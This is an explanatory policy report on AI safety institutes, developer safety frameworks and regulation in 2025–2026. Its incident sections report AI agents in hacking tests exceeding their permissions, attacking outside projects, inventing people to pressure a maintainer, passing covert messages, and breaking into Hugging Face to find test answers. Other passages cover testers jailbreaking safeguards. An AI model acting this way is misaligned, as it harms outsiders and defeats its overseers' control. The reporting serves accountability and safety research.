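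Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have put the center about level with its British counterpart. He withdrew the amendment. Under House rules, the bill could authorize at most $20 million for the center. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored a higher figure and would work on it later. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center may hire.

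The bill would write the center's present duties into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have talked about moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Moving the center there would probably strengthen its tests and make more of them secret.

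A larger draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license private auditors of frontier developers. The developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws.

A law establishing the center would have made some of the events of 2026 harder to carry out. An administration could not quietly abolish a body that Congress had created, and staff might be more willing to join one with a secure future. But the center was still open and funded when a director was removed, publication was halted and test results were disregarded, and the bill as the committee passed it would do little about any of these. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that with $20 million the center could do what it already does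 "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Congress was still negotiating the final 2027 amounts in November, and the government's temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

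## Did the UK institute and the international network keep testing?

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name four months later. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the British institute would study how AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

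Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told reporters he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's website mostly supports Kyle's claim. It lists 23 posts from 2024, and none of their titles mentions bias or free speech, so ministers seem to have dropped a subject on which the institute had published little.

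A more serious worry was that a "security" institute would neglect models that do harm without any human attacker. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle addressed this in a written statement to Parliament (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In March the institute published its approach to misuse and loss of control. It later released a test of whether models can copy themselves, and experiments on whether they would sabotage safety research. It also kept studying topics that hardly count as security, such as how well chatbots inform voters.

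The institute is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no regulatory powers and no statute of its own (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Its budget is a little under $90 million, almost six times the American center's. It is also closer to its government's leaders than the American center is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer.

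### Measuring how well models can hack

In December 2025 UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests and covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, now took them hours instead of minutes, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

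AI models' hacking ability grew faster than the institute had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

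AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two parts of the April 2026 Mythos test. In the first, models had to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

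The network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The result also depended on how much computing the testers allowed. They limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

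Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version solved it in three of ten attempts and finished The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Because models can go from failing a test to passing it within weeks, the institute planned to build simulations with active defenders.

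### When the testers' own agents misbehaved

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The cause was a hacking test that the institute had run 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

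In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted but admitted that several cases had come close.

The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice in such tests. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had a faulty task description that made it seem the agent could succeed only by going beyond its assignment, but agents with a correct description sometimes went beyond theirs too. The team stopped everything within an hour of the alert. However, the first unsanctioned actions dated from July 25, and nobody had been watching the runs live.

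The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project. It published an account in early August and planned an outside review by METR. It is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The episode is embarrassing for a body that advises others on testing, but it is fairly strong evidence that the institute was testing the most capable models under demanding conditions and was free to publish bad news about itself.

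It also gave the institute a new test. Staff put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a hard simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real systems were at risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the testers ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500.

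Clear instructions therefore removed most of the problem, though a rate of 0.4% would still matter for a model that does millions of tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world, and the institute was still testing whether this was the case. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to.

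### Did any finding change a release?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the day it published these findings, while the institute's follow-up experiments were still running. The institute's own post on the results appeared on September 28. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, but had announced it before the institute published its results. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6 came from Washington. No published account describes a British finding stopping or postponing a release.

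The institute has had more visible influence on safeguards, where developers credit it with finding vulnerabilities that they can fix before or soon after launch. According to Digital Today, the institute's testers took about six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's protections, and then got harmful answers to every malicious request they had prepared.

Critics object that access is still voluntary, so a company can refuse, limit what testers see, or launch before they have finished. Voluntary access has nonetheless become much wider since the institute's slow start with developers in 2024. By the end of 2025 the institute was working with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, according to UK AISI. Microsoft joined in May 2026 with an agreement that covers tests of its frontier models and their safeguards, which its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and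 Innovation* announced together with its US agreement. Access is also deeper, since testers can switch off some filters and have attacked the monitoring systems that companies use internally.

The reply is right about how far access has spread, but it doesn't settle what happens when the interests of the company and the institute diverge. So far they have mostly coincided, because a company benefits when someone finds a flaw it can repair. But nothing published shows how a developer would react to a finding that a model should not be released at all. Coverage also has gaps. The institute's index of posts lists no agreement with Meta or xAI, although xAI has signed one with the American center.

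The British government wants more from these companies than access. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and economic growth. Its broader agreements with several developers include commitments to work with the institute. These deals give companies a reason to cooperate and ministers a reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

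The British and American institutes jointly tested two American models in late 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download the weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
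|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover, of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model best at hacking. It finished the hacking test The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

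The institutes called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that benchmark may mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% here but 21% in the American center's own assessment, published six days earlier.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in the British test in April. That fits UK AISI's finding from the same month that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so governments have about half a year after a closed model shows a dangerous hacking skill to prepare for an open model with the same skill but no enforceable safeguards.

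The choice of Kimi K3 suited both governments because the US wanted evidence about Chinese models and Britain had promised to test both open and closed models. Their partnership had continued after the American partner was first renamed.

### The international network

In November 2024 the US hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and all were still listed in July 2026. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement but stayed in the network, and its testing center hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

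The members have also tested systems together. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, they examined AI agents and the risks of leaked personal or confidential information, fraud and cyberattacks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The members aimed to improve the tests themselves and did not use the exercise to decide whether any particular product was safe.

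At San Diego, the members adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then neither Britain nor the US had an institute with "safety" in its name, though Australia, Canada and Singapore still did. The new name describes a technical group that measures AI and leaves others to decide how much danger is acceptable, which probably made it easier for Washington to stay. In February 2026, CAISI promised to use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement (CAISI 2026).

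That month the members published eight points of agreement, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also test in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them. The members did not agree on how much to publish when details of a test could help someone do harm, or on how flexible report templates should be.

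In July they met in Seoul and issued their first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of language models. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. Differences in elicitation make results hard to compare. Two institutes that gave Mythos Preview different computing budgets would get different answers about how dangerous it is, even with identical tasks.

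Three members also wrote papers on questions left open in February, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about the details of weapons and hacking tests. France's advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The network has no common rule on which frontier models its members should test before release, or what they should do about an alarming result.

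Britain has meanwhile built smaller partnerships. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after the first Mythos test, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. She said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Agreements with Australia and Germany followed in May and June. These partnerships may matter more than the network if the US government loses interest in it, but none of the partners has a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they still need American companies to give them access to their models.

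The network's next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents. AISI announced the Seoul document on July 23. Two days later, agents in its hacking test began contacting strangers.

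## Did developers keep their safety frameworks?

The companies whose models the British institute tests also have their own safety frameworks. Trump could not revoke these in 2025 because they belong to the companies, but the biggest developers have rewritten theirs several times.

### How a framework works

METR introduced the idea in 2023. A typical framework works in four steps.

1. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
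2. Staff test new models to see how close they are to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Some stop customers from misusing the model, and others stop thieves from taking the weights.
4. Someone at the company decides whether the tests and safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations and senior executives decide.

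Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its framework illustrates what the safeguards involve. In October 2024 the company planned four layers against misuse. It would vet customers who needed looser filters. Small AI models called classifiers would scan questions and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough checks would follow, and staff would quickly fix any new jailbreak. The company's plans against theft even included planting fake model weights to expose intruders.

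The tests are harder to get right. Anthropic originally wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still well short of a threshold, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. After a year it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and could not predict it confidently. It had also skipped some basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, and had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. These were small lapses, and the company promised to track its compliance better, but it mostly dealt with the gaps between policy and practice by changing the policy.

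### Which companies published one

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the time of the Paris summit, including four that had joined days earlier. In its 2025 comparison, METR counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the summit, so the deadline probably had some effect. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025.

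The other eight were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Several do not build frontier models. Z.ai's absence is the most serious because the American testing center rated its GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model of June 2026. METR's count included nearly every leading American developer and no Chinese one.

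### Anthropic's rewrite

In 2025, Anthropic still described its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise was also meant to give the company a strong reason to build safeguards quickly, since it would have to stop training until they were ready.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowly loosened its framework by no longer requiring its next level of security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

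The big change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the measures the company would take by itself from those it recommended to the whole industry. Under an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a lead over its rivals. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps the appendix.

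In exchange, the company took on more reporting duties. It now publishes Risk Reports covering all its released models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board, the power to request external reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used eight claims to argue that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

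Outsiders can check some of the roadmap goals, at least in principle. In February, Anthropic set out to build an automated tool for finding jailbreaks in its filters against biological and chemical weapons. By January 2027, the tool had to do at least as well as all the outside hackers in the company's reward program combined. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, but the company both set the goal and judged the result.

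*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in a policy that the company won't follow in practice. But GovAI also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument from honesty is fair, but an unconditional promise is useful even when a company might break it, because breaking it is embarrassing and gives employees and journalists a violation to point to, while using an exception written into the policy is much easier.

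### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's December 2023 framework uses risk levels to limit what the company may release or develop (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). OpenAI said then that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger (Fortune, 2025). This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "high" in the new version describes what the model can do without them.

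OpenAI loosened its framework more clearly by dropping a whole category. It used to test models for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, but now relies on its terms of service and monitoring to address that danger. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the LessWrong forum found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

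Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The second, from February 2025, added a way to handle deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In April 2026 the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders a year earlier. An analysis of DeepMind's update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates it an improvement overall but finds its section on governance thin. Google's staff still make the judgments, with little outside accountability.

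Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level. xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores. To guard against loss of control, it set a precise but very undemanding target of a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public honesty test.

At four of the five companies, what rivals do can change what the company has promised.

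| Developer | In place by | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its use of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Its thresholds count only harm that its model would "uniquely" make possible |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
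| Anthropic | February 2026 | It holds back for safety's sake only while it is ahead |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that before adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival, it would confirm that the dangers had really changed. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company that withholds a similar model prevents little harm and loses customers and influence. But every company can use another's release to justify its own, and the industry ends up about as careful as its least careful member. The Seoul text made no exception for what rivals do, though it allowed changes that were publicly explained, and the companies have mostly explained theirs.

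### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, regularly grades the leading AI companies. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and news reports, and on a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The grades below come from the index and use the American school scale, in which F is a failing grade.

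| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

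The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". They gave the lowest grades for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. They credited companies with research on reading models' internal workings and written reasoning, but judged this work inadequate for controlling a sufficiently capable system.

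Rankings can mislead here. Meta's grade improved only from D to D+, but it rose from sixth place to fourth because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell.

The Future of Life Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and its panel included researchers who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already concluded in 2025 that "self-regulation simply isn't working", according to the institute. The grades may still be right, but a panel that doubted the danger would surely have graded differently. The method also rewards disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. Mistral objected that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection holds for controls against ordinary misuse, but a customer who wants to do harm will not add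 any.

Anyone can check the finding about pause promises by comparing the old texts with the new ones, so it depends little on who sat on the panel. The texts alone don't show how the frameworks worked in practice, but an accident that same month did show this for one of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to cut them off from the internet. AI agents got around the restrictions, passed messages to each other through a system not meant for messaging, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

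Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible (OpenAI, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed once they had repaired the affected system.

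The agents seem to have been chasing a score, with no wider plan. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, also described the behavior as score-seeking (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

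OpenAI's framework did little to prevent the incident because it was mostly a process for measuring a model's abilities and then choosing safeguards for them. In this case the testing itself was dangerous, and the safeguards were off so that the results would be accurate. OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and its main training runs, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. The same weakness appeared at the British institute later that month, so the problem is with this kind of testing and not just with one company.

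### The pauses

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

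The framework did have an effect at this point. Once OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be at the critical level, it began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Automated systems were to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

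Yet OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after that decision. It also said it would revise the current framework because it needed a broader approach.

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed its own pause. Its models had taken unauthorized actions in several hacking tests, including the British one. The company had stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its product work. Most of the training had resumed by September.

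Neither company's framework had specified these pauses. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence clarifying that it could pause even when its policy did not require it. The companies chose what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

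Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Both companies had spent two years making their promises conditional on what rivals did, so it was consistent for them to support a mechanism that would bind those rivals too. This suggests the rival clauses came from real worry about competition as well as from convenience. But the endorsement commits the companies to little while no such mechanism exists.

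### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it roughly when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The danger is that developers would have less time to understand each model before the next one.

The threshold has been hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on subjective judgment. In April, the company clarified that the threshold meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. By the August risk report, it had revised the threshold again.

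In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording gave readers little reason to expect an estimate so close to two.

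METR knew this because Anthropic had let its staff work at the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, up to October 29, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

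METR published its results on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

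METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the threshold concerns only AI's contribution. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, short of double. If the true pace was three times the old one, the same share would give 2.6 times. Whether AI alone doubled the pace therefore depends on the overall speedup and AI's share of it, and METR considers both numbers very uncertain.

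*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's official view was more careful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

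On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the company had met it, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. The clearer statement appeared in a filing made while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing.

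The episode is the best evidence so far in the frameworks' favor. Anthropic set a threshold, let outsiders examine it with internal data, and conceded the point while the evidence was still ambiguous. But the public could not follow the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is both a sensible safety reason and a commercial one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

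### The November delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment work and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models to let safety and security measures keep up.

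This was the first of the pauses that did not follow an accident. Critics such as Adler had asked for this kind of pause. Its effect may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its results can carry over to the next model.

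In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up AI research, and a slower pace at the frontier. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that he hoped to formalize over time. For now, the company's strictest measures are voluntary, as is the policy they add to.

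### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union has done more than any company to fix parts of these frameworks in place. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, and decide before going ahead with a model whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must act, for example by holding back the release.

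Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying duties in the Act either way. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. IBM and Mistral were among the Seoul signatories missing from METR's count, having failed to publish a safety framework voluntarily. The Commission now expects one from them for any of their models above the threshold.

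The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A contested case is unlikely to end in a fine within four months, so early signs of the Code's influence are more likely to appear in what companies write.

Nine weeks before the enforcement date, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for regulators, explaining how its practices line up with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four dangers the Code names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last of these brings back persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework thirteen months earlier, when no law required the company to keep testing for it.

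The Code lets companies write their own tests for what counts as acceptable, much as they set their own thresholds at Seoul, though the AI Office can now challenge the result. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its older framework. It notes that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and it can change those practices as it likes.

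## Do transparency-only state laws mark consolidation or retreat?

In the United States, only states have written safety frameworks into law. California did so in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois has since enacted its own version, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York both considered stricter measures before passing transparency laws, which require developers to disclose and report on their safety practices but let them decide what is safe enough.

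### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some versions of them built by other companies. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

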